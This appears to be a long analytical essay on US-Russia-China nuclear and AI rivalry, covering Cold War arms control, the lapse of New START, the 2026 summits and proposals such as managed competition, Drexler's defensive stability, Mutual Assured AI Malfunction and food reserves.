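By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were following each other at dangerously close range, and an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967. The 1972 agreement forbids captains to aim weapons at each other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine searchlights on their bridges. Acts like these had alarmed the captain of the submarine B-59 in 1962. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), concluded that serious incidents had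 become less frequent, though the navies kept the exact numbers secret. The navies kept meeting every year after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other contacts stopped.

The SALT agreements, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, achieved less. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so SALT I froze the number of launchers but did not limit warheads. Both sides then fitted several warheads to each missile, and the world total of warheads kept rising until 1986. The ABM Treaty probably did more for stability. It restricted missile defences, so each side was confident that its missiles would get through and did not have to build more to overcome the other's defences.

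These agreements did not end the rivalry. Soviet leaders were already expanding their secret biological weapons programme in 1972, the year they signed SALT I. The US Senate never ratified SALT II following the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and by 1983 relations were about as bad as they had been in 1962.

### Inspectors and deep cuts

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met, in Geneva in November 1985, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik the following October they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because of Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. Fourteen months later they signed the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country.

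START followed in July 1991. Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* (2026) calls it the two countries' first major attempt to reduce their strategic arsenals. That autumn President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, and Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. Both leaders acted without a treaty or any means of verification.

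The world now has 83% fewer warheads than in 1986, but treaties account for only part of the reduction. START required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy launchers, not warheads, so governments dismantled most of the warheads by choice. The Soviet Union's collapse also left Russia unable to afford its old arsenal.

The cuts also did more to limit the damage a war would do than to reduce the chance of war. The chance that Russia and the United States will use their remaining warheads depends more on crises and on relations between the two governments than on how many warheads they have.

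### Did the treaties improve relations?

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline forced the Soviet Union to retreat. On this view, the treaties formalized a retreat that was coming anyway. Gorbachev's remarks to the Politburo shortly before the Reykjavik summit support this argument. He said that the country was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race.

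The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *For the Soul of Mankind* (2007), gives more weight to Gorbachev himself. Earlier Soviet leaders had also faced a weak economy but kept arming. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) adds that Soviet and Western scientists who met through groups such as Pugwash helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept restraint and inspections.

Good relations were not a precondition for serious arms talks. The Reykjavik summit took place "amid enormous geopolitical tension", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026), and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty before Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell. But the treaties can't have started the easing of the rivalry, because Gorbachev was already looking for a way out of the arms race when he negotiated them.

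In 1972 the superpowers also held summits and signed the SALT agreements, but Soviet leaders still wanted to compete, and the improvement in relations lasted less than a decade. Agreements seem to have helped leaders who already wanted to end the rivalry, by giving each of them evidence that the other meant it, but they did not change the minds of leaders who wanted to keep competing.

### How the treaties came apart

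The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, when its relations with Russia were fairly good, to build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that had not entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

The INF Treaty failed over cheating. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles of the kind the treaty prohibited.

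The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, and the treaty then broke down because of the war in Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 and demanded an end to American support for Ukraine. Both sides stopped exchanging data, but neither began a large build-up. The State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded the treaty's warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024.

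The limits thus held fairly well for three years without inspections or data, which suggests both governments thought the limits served their interests. The treaty had also shaped those interests, because both had planned their new missiles and submarines assuming the limits would stay.

### How long rivalries end

Most treaties manage a rivalry without ending it, but rivalries do end. *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026) uses data on 139 rivalries since 1815 from a book by Karen Rasler, William Thompson and Sumit Ganguly. In 76 of them (55%), tension eased without either side losing its ability to compete. Another 48 ended when one side suffered a decisive defeat or collapsed, and in the remaining 15 one side gave up the contest to avoid war.

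The record looks worse for contests over leadership. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Both cases since 1945 stayed peaceful. Defenders of deterrence can cite them as support, but two cases are too few to prove much.

Kupchan studied 20 attempts at lasting peace, half of which failed. Each began when a state with too many enemies decided to befriend one of them. In 1895, for example, the United States demanded a say in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Britain was also worried about Germany, and its navy lacked the ships for a war with the United States, so the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, gave way and accepted arbitration. Over the next few years the two countries traded concessions on fishing rights, Alaska's border and the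 Panama Canal, starting with the easier issues. Businesses and newspapers then began to promote the friendship, and by about 1903 Britain was abandoning its plans for war with the United States.

Kupchan found that trade did not bring peace, and that dictatorships could make peace as reliably as democracies. When attempts failed, domestic opponents were usually the cause. His account fits Gorbachev, who was under severe pressure and conceded first. It is less encouraging about the United States and China, because neither has a more dangerous enemy that would give it a reason to befriend the other.

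In *How Rivalries End*, Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly examined 32 attempts to reduce tension between rivals. They found that successful attempts usually followed a shock that made leaders rethink their policy and their view of the enemy. The other side also had to respond, and both sides had to keep trying.

The political scientist D. Scott Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, warned against declaring a rivalry over just because the fighting had stopped, and also looked for public evidence that the two sides had settled their dispute. His *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998) analysed 63 long rivalries and found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue best explained when they ended. It also found that a rivalry became more likely to end the longer it lasted.

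This finding weakens the claim that rivalry makes war almost certain eventually. Suppose a rivalry has a 1% chance each year of causing a nuclear war and a 2% chance of ending peacefully. The chance that war comes first is then about one in three. But another rivalry may follow. The contest between Washington and Moscow revived within about 25 years of the Soviet collapse, and Washington's rivalry with China had begun by then.

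*Forever Competition* (2024) argues that the rivalry between the United States and China will not end easily. It says people notice threats more readily than reassurance, so Americans would probably go on seeing China as a rival even if it accommodated American interests, became a democracy or collapsed. It recommends aiming for sustained Chinese reform, because a government that has not decided what would end a rivalry will find it harder to stop competing.

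### Since New START expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators discussed an informal six-month arrangement in February 2026, which the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed but American officials did not. That month the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

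Nobody outside the US and Russian governments can be sure that the two countries are keeping to the old limits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has 1,596 warheads on its land-based and submarine missiles, slightly more than the old limit of 1,550, but such estimates are too rough to show a breach. The Federation of American Scientists says the two countries could almost double their deployed arsenals by fully loading every missile and bomber, but considers that very unlikely.

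The August 2026 plans for American nuclear strategy put more emphasis on small nuclear strikes in a regional war and less on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) notes that less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces could remove a reason to build more long-range weapons. But more emphasis on small strikes could make nuclear use in a regional war more likely, so a smaller arms race would not necessarily mean a lower risk.

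The United States says it wants a better treaty that covers Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to negotiate limits until Russia and the United States have made deep cuts. The sizes of the three arsenals make limits hard to agree on. An equal ceiling at China's 620 warheads would require the United States to cut its stockpile by 83% and Russia by 86%, while a ceiling at the American level would let China expand its arsenal sixfold. A freeze at current numbers would commit China to a permanently smaller arsenal than the other two.

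China ties arms control to other disputes. It broke off nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan and trade restrictions. Russia discussed nuclear weapons separately from other disputes for much of the Cold War, but now says it won't. If both hold to this, new limits will have to wait for better relations.

Some lower-level contact continues. Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France met in New York in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). American officials have also talked quietly with China about its arsenal and an American accusation that it secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020.

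### Keeping people in control of nuclear use

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022, but Russia joined neither statement.

These pledges required governments to give up little, since none was openly planning to hand the decision to a computer. They also can't be verified from outside the way a limit on missile silos can, because satellites can't inspect software. And because the pledges cover only the final decision, governments can still use AI for warning and advice, which could mislead the person who decides.

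The November 2024 statement was nevertheless a rare agreement on nuclear policy between the United States and China, reached while their formal nuclear talks were suspended. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated threats bring a state little advantage, and that rivals therefore have little to lose by giving them up. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association urged the five powers to negotiate a binding declaration on human control.

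### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a short joint declaration, they repeated the 1985 sentence about nuclear war and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for the dialogue and no steps towards limits. Putin acknowledged that the declaration was not ambitious and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

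The only hint of a change came from Xi. In his published remarks, he called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as China has long done. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he left out China's usual condition that Russia and the United States make deep cuts first. The omission could be a deliberate opening or just the result of a shorter text.

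The new dialogue may add little to the one the five powers have held since 2010. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says those talks have produced no tangible results on arms control. It also says the Shenzhen text is weaker than the five powers' statement of January 2022, which named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal.

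The declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts this with Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 statement, which named the wars in Afghanistan and Cambodia and between Iran and Iraq. But the three leaders did defend the immunity of state officials and criticise the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The security analyst Jonathan Eyal told Reuters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer", a criticism that could also have been made of the Concert of Europe in the 1820s.

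The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed record. Two years after Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on it, they signed the INF Treaty. The five powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. After 1985, Gorbachev also made substantial concessions, including destroying more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. The Shenzhen declaration contains no such concession from any of the three.

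## Proposals to limit the rivalry

Many analysts expect the rivalries to continue unless a leader makes concessions like Gorbachev's. They look for ways to survive the rivalries by making crises rarer, making each crisis less likely to escalate, or limiting the damage if war comes.

| Proposal | What states would do | Main effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Managed competition | Agree limits, keep crisis channels open, show restraint over Taiwan | Fewer crises, less escalation |
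| Defensive stability | Build defences that rivals can verify | Less escalation, less damage |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI | Fewer bids for dominance |
| Protective measures | Stop outbreaks early, store food | Less damage |

### Managed competition

*Competition Without Catastrophe* (Sullivan and Campbell, 2019) describes a growing consensus that the era of American engagement with China was over, and asks how the United States could both challenge China and coexist with it. Sullivan and Campbell later helped run President Biden's China policy. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, calls his proposal "managed strategic competition". In an interview with NDU Press (2022), he described a minimum set of rules based on a detailed understanding of each side's red lines. The two countries would still compete over military strength,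 influence, trade and technology within those rules.

In *Avoiding U.S.-China Competition Is Futile*, Heath and Thompson (2018) argued against trying to end the competition, because plans to defuse it leave its structural causes in place. They also argued that needlessly aggressive strategies make those causes worse.

*Stabilizing the U.S.-China Rivalry* (Mazarr, Kerrigan and Lenain, 2025) sets out a detailed programme for limiting the rivalry. Washington would reject absolute victory over China as a goal and accept the Communist Party as a legitimate government. Both countries would reopen trusted lines of communication between senior officials, limit cyberattacks, and give up technologies that threaten the other's nuclear deterrent. In the South China Sea, each side would spell out which actions it would not tolerate, and the United States might publicise fewer of its patrols.

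One proposal on Taiwan is meant to make China see war as dangerous and waiting as tolerable. The United States would state that it neither supports Taiwanese independence nor opposes peaceful unification, and would use its influence to stop Taiwan from raising tensions. China would reaffirm that it prefers peaceful means and that it would use force only in extreme circumstances.

The research organisation RAND published this work in 2025 but later withdrew it "for further review", without giving a reason. RAND's *Publication Withdrawn*, a general notice, says such withdrawals are very rare and may be due to quality or "for other reasons". The proposals are therefore best treated as the three researchers' own.

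Restraint over Taiwan could reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe more than any communication link. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030 a 25% chance and thought it would multiply the risk by 2.3. If those medians can be combined, ruling out an invasion would cut the risk by over 40%, compared with 25% for a crisis-communication network. The superforecasters' figures imply a cut of about 21%. These are upper limits on what restraint could achieve, because a world without an invasion would probably be calmer in other ways too.

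Mike Gallagher, a former US congressman whom Mazarr and colleagues quote, thinks that seeking dialogue instead of containment creates "a permissive environment that feeds Xi Jinping's appetite for conquest". They reply that reassurance works only alongside firm deterrence, and their plan for Taiwan would keep war dangerous and its outcome uncertain for China. This reply addresses Gallagher's objection better than a problem they raise themselves. The United States mostly wants to preserve the status quo around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and in technology, while China wants to change it in all three, so an agreement to respect it would ask more of China. Mazarr and colleagues also acknowledge that Beijing tends to cut military channels in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

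### What Washington and Beijing mean by stability

In 2026 the two governments adopted some of this programme. At talks in Beijing in May, Xi and Trump agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Xi's definition, which includes cooperation as "the mainstay", competition "within proper limits" and differences that both sides can manage. Xi also warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to "clashes and even conflicts".

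The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* treats this as a real change, because Chinese leaders had spent the previous decade refusing to describe the relationship as competition. But the two governments mean different things by stability. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* compares their accounts of the meeting. The White House emphasised trade deals and did not mention Taiwan, while Chinese officials tied stability to American respect for China's "core interests", of which Taiwan is the most important. Washington could therefore regard an arms sale to Taiwan as routine while Beijing regards it as a breach of the understanding.

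Some Chinese analysts may see stability as a phase in a longer contest. A report by a research institute of China's Ministry of State Security centers on the idea of "strategic stalemate", according to War on the Rocks. Mao Zedong used that term in 1938 for the middle stage of a long war, in which the weaker side builds up strength before it counterattacks. The institute advises the party's leaders, but Xi may not share its view.

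After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for incidents involving AI and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected formal talks on AI to begin by November. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the summit left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

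Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for the new relationship. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, one of the statements Mazarr and colleagues had suggested. Earlier presidents had said the same, so the statement reassures China without conceding anything new.

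US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes an incident from spring 2026 which suggests that this rule might achieve little by itself. An American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

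The title of Biddle's article may overstate the danger, since boarding one ship would not necessarily lead to war. But people were involved throughout, so the Shenzhen rule would not have prevented the mistake. A working channel might have prevented it if American officials had been willing to ask China about the cargo first.

Russia has no comparable new arrangement with the United States. Its Foreign Policy Concept of March 2023 expresses interest in strategic parity and peaceful coexistence with the United States, but says the prospects depend on Washington giving up its "policy of power-domination". Chinese and Russian official texts both accept coexistence in principle if the United States changes its conduct on disputed issues.

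### Drexler's bet on defence

Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants to change what rivals build. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no state can be confident of winning such a race. Experts disagree about what even current AI can do, and AI speeds up AI research, which makes sudden advances more likely. Governments also don't know what their rivals have already stolen or broken into. Chinese hackers, for example, had access to critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023.

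Drexler thinks even a clear lead would be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed state that expected to lose everything might act while it still could. For example, it might explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to wreck data centres across hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler assigns payoffs to two states' choices between defence and dominance. If both settle for defence, each gets 95. If only one seeks dominance, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek dominance, each faces a gamble between gaining 100 and losing 100.

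On these numbers alone, a state does better by seeking dominance, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 100 instead of 95. If the rival also seeks dominance, the state gets an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss. Drexler's figures therefore form a prisoner's dilemma, which uncertainty does not remove.

The argument works only if defences can protect a state that holds back. Suppose they can, and that an attacker would lose 100 if its bid for dominance failed. The bid is then worth making only if its chance of success is above 97.5%, and the technology is too unpredictable for anyone to be that confident. But this result assumes that dominance is worth barely more than peace. If a government valued dominance at 200, a 65% chance would be enough. Drexler concedes that his figures are based on material welfare and may undervalue things such as recovering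 "sacred national soil". Many Chinese leaders would put Taiwan in that category.

Under his proposal, rivals could keep racing for now and later use the factories and AI systems built for the race to produce defences on a huge scale. Each side would let the other check agreed facts about its weapons while hiding the rest, an arrangement he calls structured transparency. For example, a country might prove that its interceptor has a range of at most 20 kilometres while keeping the workings of the guidance system secret.

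Drexler expects AI to deliver secure software first, then better verification, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and overwhelming defences only at the end. But AI could help attackers long before those defences exist. He suggests starting with joint work on verification and safety standards, since the rivals would lose little by it even if the larger plan failed. That is reasonable, but they would still have to rely on deterrence through the most uncertain years.

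### Can defence be told from offence?

Drexler believes advanced AI could ease the security dilemma in both of the ways Jervis identified, by giving defence the advantage over offence and by making the two easy to tell apart. But whether a weapon is defensive often depends on what else its owner has.

Missile defence is the clearest example of a defensive weapon that can help an attacker. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and its rival has a shield that can stop 20. The shield makes little difference against a full attack, since 280 missiles would get through. But if the rival struck first and destroyed 95% of the missiles, the shield could stop the remaining 15, and a first strike that would otherwise have failed would succeed. The superpowers restricted missile defences in 1972 for this reason.

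Other defences vary widely:

| Defence | How it could help an attacker | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range interceptor drones | Cover advancing troops | Range and numbers |
| National missile defence | Stop what survives a first strike | Number of interceptors, but not how well they work |
| Software that finds security flaws | Find flaws in the rival's systems too | Very little |
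| Vaccines | Protect the attacker from its own biological weapon | Which vaccines a country stores in bulk |

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets, because civilian and military AI often work in the same way and are closely integrated. They propose deliberately making the two kinds different, through a cartel of leading states and companies that would require distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Companies would join to keep access to profitable markets.

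A cartel that used watermarks could make honest members easier to check, but a state that wanted to cheat could leave the watermark off. Defensive stability is therefore most plausible for physical weapons with a limited range and least plausible for software, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to stop each other from gaining dominance, by force if necessary. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

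They reason that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or failed. If it kept control of the system, it could overpower them. If it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Sabotage would rise through five levels:

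1. Spying on AI companies and their staff.
2. Secretly spoiling the training of an AI model or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable. States would tell each other what would provoke each level of response. They would build large data centres far from cities and agree not to bury them, as the superpowers once agreed to leave themselves open to missiles. They could also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site complied with the rules.

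*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics of MAIM. It points out that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, works by prevention rather than retaliation, so the saboteur does not need to survive an attack or prove who was responsible for one.

Their example of prevention is American action against Iran's nuclear programme. This is not reassuring, because the United States was at war with Iran within a year of their article. China, unlike Iran, can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

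### Detection, red lines and escalation

To sabotage a dangerous project, a state must first find it. The researcher Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals can observe each other's AI work well enough. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks.

False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose that one project in 50 is dangerous, and that an intelligence agency flags 90% of the dangerous projects but also 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so a government that attacked all of them would mostly be attacking harmless projects.

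The main red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people doing the research. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that such a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. They add that vague threats can also deter, as American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the US power grid.

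Full automation of AI research would be harder to recognise than an attack on a power grid, because AI companies already use AI in their research. A rival would have to judge when AI assistance had become full automation, probably from stolen messages and patterns of computer use. The two sides could disagree in good faith about whether anyone had crossed that threshold.

Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it was sabotaged or gave up voluntarily, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. That would only delay a bid for dominance, whereas the proposal was meant to prevent one, but a delay could still be valuable.

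Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge that MAIM would cause escalation by arguing that the race itself creates the temptation to attack. They are partly right, since a government that feared a rival's AI would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy. But they also want states to prepare more cyberattacks and leave data centres exposed, which would make an attack easier.

Mazarr, one of the critics, later joined Kerrigan and Lenain in proposing nearly the opposite. Under their proposal, each country would warn that it would respond immediately and proportionally to interference with its laboratories, data centres or chip factories. Governments would have to choose between the two policies, because one relies on sabotage of data centres to keep the peace and the other calls for retaliation against it.

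The case for sabotage also depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or block every missile. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. The attacker could never test its whole plan in advance. If Fearon is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion and would have less reason to attack a data centre. But Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so exaggerated fear could still cause an attack.

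Some researchers have recently looked for ways to achieve restraint without the threat of sabotage. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that rivals can't verify a promise to hold back. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI from earlier arms control, starting with the 1963 test-ban talks. Seismometers could at least detect many underground explosions from abroad, whereas a training run produces no comparable signal.

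### Protection that does not depend on the rival

Some measures need no agreement between the rivals and would save lives whether a disaster began with war, an accident or nature. They do little to prevent crises, but they could greatly reduce the damage.

Companies that make DNA to order can help prevent engineered diseases by refusing requests for the genes of known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues use this as a model for how AI companies could block dangerous requests. Drexler suggests that advanced AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone finishes making an organism that could cause a pandemic. He admits that such surveillance could itself become dystopian.

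Both ideas work better against small groups than against great powers, which can make DNA in their own laboratories and exempt those laboratories from monitoring. Stopping a state's weapon would mean limiting its spread after release. Hendrycks and colleagues believe attackers have a strong advantage because they can choose a disease that has no vaccine. Close-fitting respirators and filtered air partly offset this advantage, because they block airborne particles whatever organism they carry. A country could stockpile respirators for essential workers, who would keep food, water and power going while scientists developed a vaccine.

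Food reserves could save many of the people who would otherwise starve after a nuclear war. A person living mainly on grain needs about 0.6 kilograms a day, or 220 kilograms a year. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, a year's supply costs about $55. The table applies these figures to the smallest and largest wars in Xia and colleagues' famine study.

| Soot from the war | People without food | Grain for one year | Cost of the grain |
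|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 255 million | 56 million tonnes | $14 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 5.3 billion | 1.2 billion tonnes | $290 billion |

Storage and transport would add to these costs. Even so, a year's supply for the smallest war would cost about 0.5% of the world's annual military spending. But after the largest war, harvests would stay poor for years. Five years of grain for 5.3 billion people would equal nearly two world harvests, and no government could buy that much without causing hunger now. Reserves could at best give people time to switch to hardier crops and foods that need little sunlight.

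A government with large food reserves may be more willing to risk war because it expects to be able to feed its people afterwards. The effect is probably small for great powers, because food reserves would not protect their cities from nuclear weapons. Rivals may still mistake stockpiling for preparation to start a war. Mazarr and colleagues quote the American scholar Hal Brands, who lists China's hoarding of food and fuel among signs that it may be preparing for war. But China could be storing grain against blockade, drought or a war started by another country. Countries could ease such suspicions by publishing the size of their reserves and storing some of the grain abroad, in poor countries that depend on imports.

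## Proposals to end the rivalry

Even with hotlines, verified defences and food reserves, the great powers would still plan for war with each other. More ambitious proposals are meant to remove their reasons for doing so. Some would settle the disputes most likely to start a war, some would have one side win, and others would put the most dangerous weapons under common institutions.

### O'Hanlon's programme

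Michael O'Hanlon, director of foreign-policy research at the Brookings Institution, set out a programme in *A vision and policy agenda for a safer world*, which Brookings published in December 2025. He worries that AI and modern biology could together create a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. Governments would have to cooperate to control these technologies, because laboratories and computers are hard to identify from outside. But they have little reason to cooperate while they are planning to use the same technologies against each other. O'Hanlon therefore gives priority to easing the territorial disputes that could start a war, above all those over Ukraine and Taiwan. His programme also includes controls on technology, work on climate change and pandemics, and a renewed effort against poverty.

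O'Hanlon wants to make war about as unlikely as it was in the 1990s while keeping strong deterrence. He does not promise to end old rivalries. If he succeeded, the great powers might still compete but would have much less reason to plan for war.

O'Hanlon's preference for settling disputes first is open to question, though it makes more sense for AI and biology than for nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed on the 1963 test ban and the INF Treaty while Germany was still divided, but they could check those agreements with seismometers, satellites and inspectors. For AI and biology, O'Hanlon suggests screening access to gene-synthesis tools, using AI to detect illicit work, and "societal verification" of what leading scientists are doing. He warns that this could become oppressive surveillance. A country also needs far more trust to let a rival monitor its leading scientists than to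 let the rival's satellites count its missile silos.

For nuclear weapons, he would start with transparency and predictability instead of the equal limits of earlier treaties. Counting defensive and offensive weapons together would make parity harder to define, which might give the three powers less reason to match each other. China would then not have to accept a permanently smaller arsenal. But openness may hurt China more than the others, since a country with fewer missiles depends more on hiding them. The Shenzhen summit made little progress toward any of this, although Trump's stated goal was denuclearisation, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026).

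O'Hanlon said he would develop the programme in a book. His Brookings profile page lists his newest book as *To Dare Mighty Things* (O'Hanlon, 2026), a history of American defence strategy. The plan for Ukraine already exists in detail, but the one for Taiwan is only a sketch.

### Protecting Ukraine outside NATO

Brookings' *Backstopping Ukraine's long-term security* (2023), which O'Hanlon wrote with Lise Howard of Georgetown University, rejects the two usual ideas for protecting Ukraine after the war. They argue that NATO membership would make Russia hostile indefinitely, because Russia could never join the alliance itself, and that supplying weapons alone would not be enough. Israel manages with that kind of help, but it has nuclear weapons and divided neighbours.

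One proposal is for a new organisation, the Atlantic-Asian Security Community. It would station at least several thousand Western troops in Ukraine, including Americans, as trainers and monitors. The force would be too small to defeat an invasion, but an invasion would probably kill some of the troops and bring their countries into the war. Member countries would promise to defend the mission, though not necessarily each other. An Indian general might command the mission. Russia could apply to join the organisation once it gave up its claims on its neighbours, perhaps in 2035 or 2040.

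In a later version, Howard and O'Hanlon (2024) say the plan could work with or without a peace treaty. It depends, however, on foreign troops in Ukraine. In November 2026 the United States was offering Kyiv guarantees outside NATO, but Rublev and Fenin (2026), in *Rastorgnut kontakt*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, report that Moscow opposes any such deployment. If the troops went in anyway, the plan would be a new form of deterrence and would not settle the disputes between Russia and the West.

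Troops stationed as a tripwire can also raise the risk of a great-power war while making an invasion less likely. If, for example, Russia had a 20% chance of attacking Ukraine again without the troops there, and 5% of such attacks would grow into a war with the United States, the chance of a US war would be 1%. If the troops cut the chance of an attack to 5%, but half of all attacks would then draw in the United States, the chance of a US war would rise to 2.5%. With that risk of escalation, the troops would have to cut the chance of an attack below 2% to make a great-power war less likely.

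### A commonwealth for Taiwan

O'Hanlon suggests that China and Taiwan explore a federation, confederation or commonwealth that would permanently preserve Taiwan's autonomy. China could then say that the country was whole. George Yeo, a former foreign minister of Singapore, has also proposed a Chinese commonwealth, according to Modern Diplomacy's *A Chinese Commonwealth* (2025).

A vague formula probably would not settle the dispute, because it is about more than names. Templeman (2026), writing for Brookings, argues that for the Communist Party the dispute has always been about sovereignty and the party's own legitimacy, and that Beijing mainly wants to compel acceptance of its right to rule the island. A commonwealth that recognised this right would leave Taiwan's autonomy dependent on Beijing keeping its word, and one that denied it would not give Beijing what it wants.

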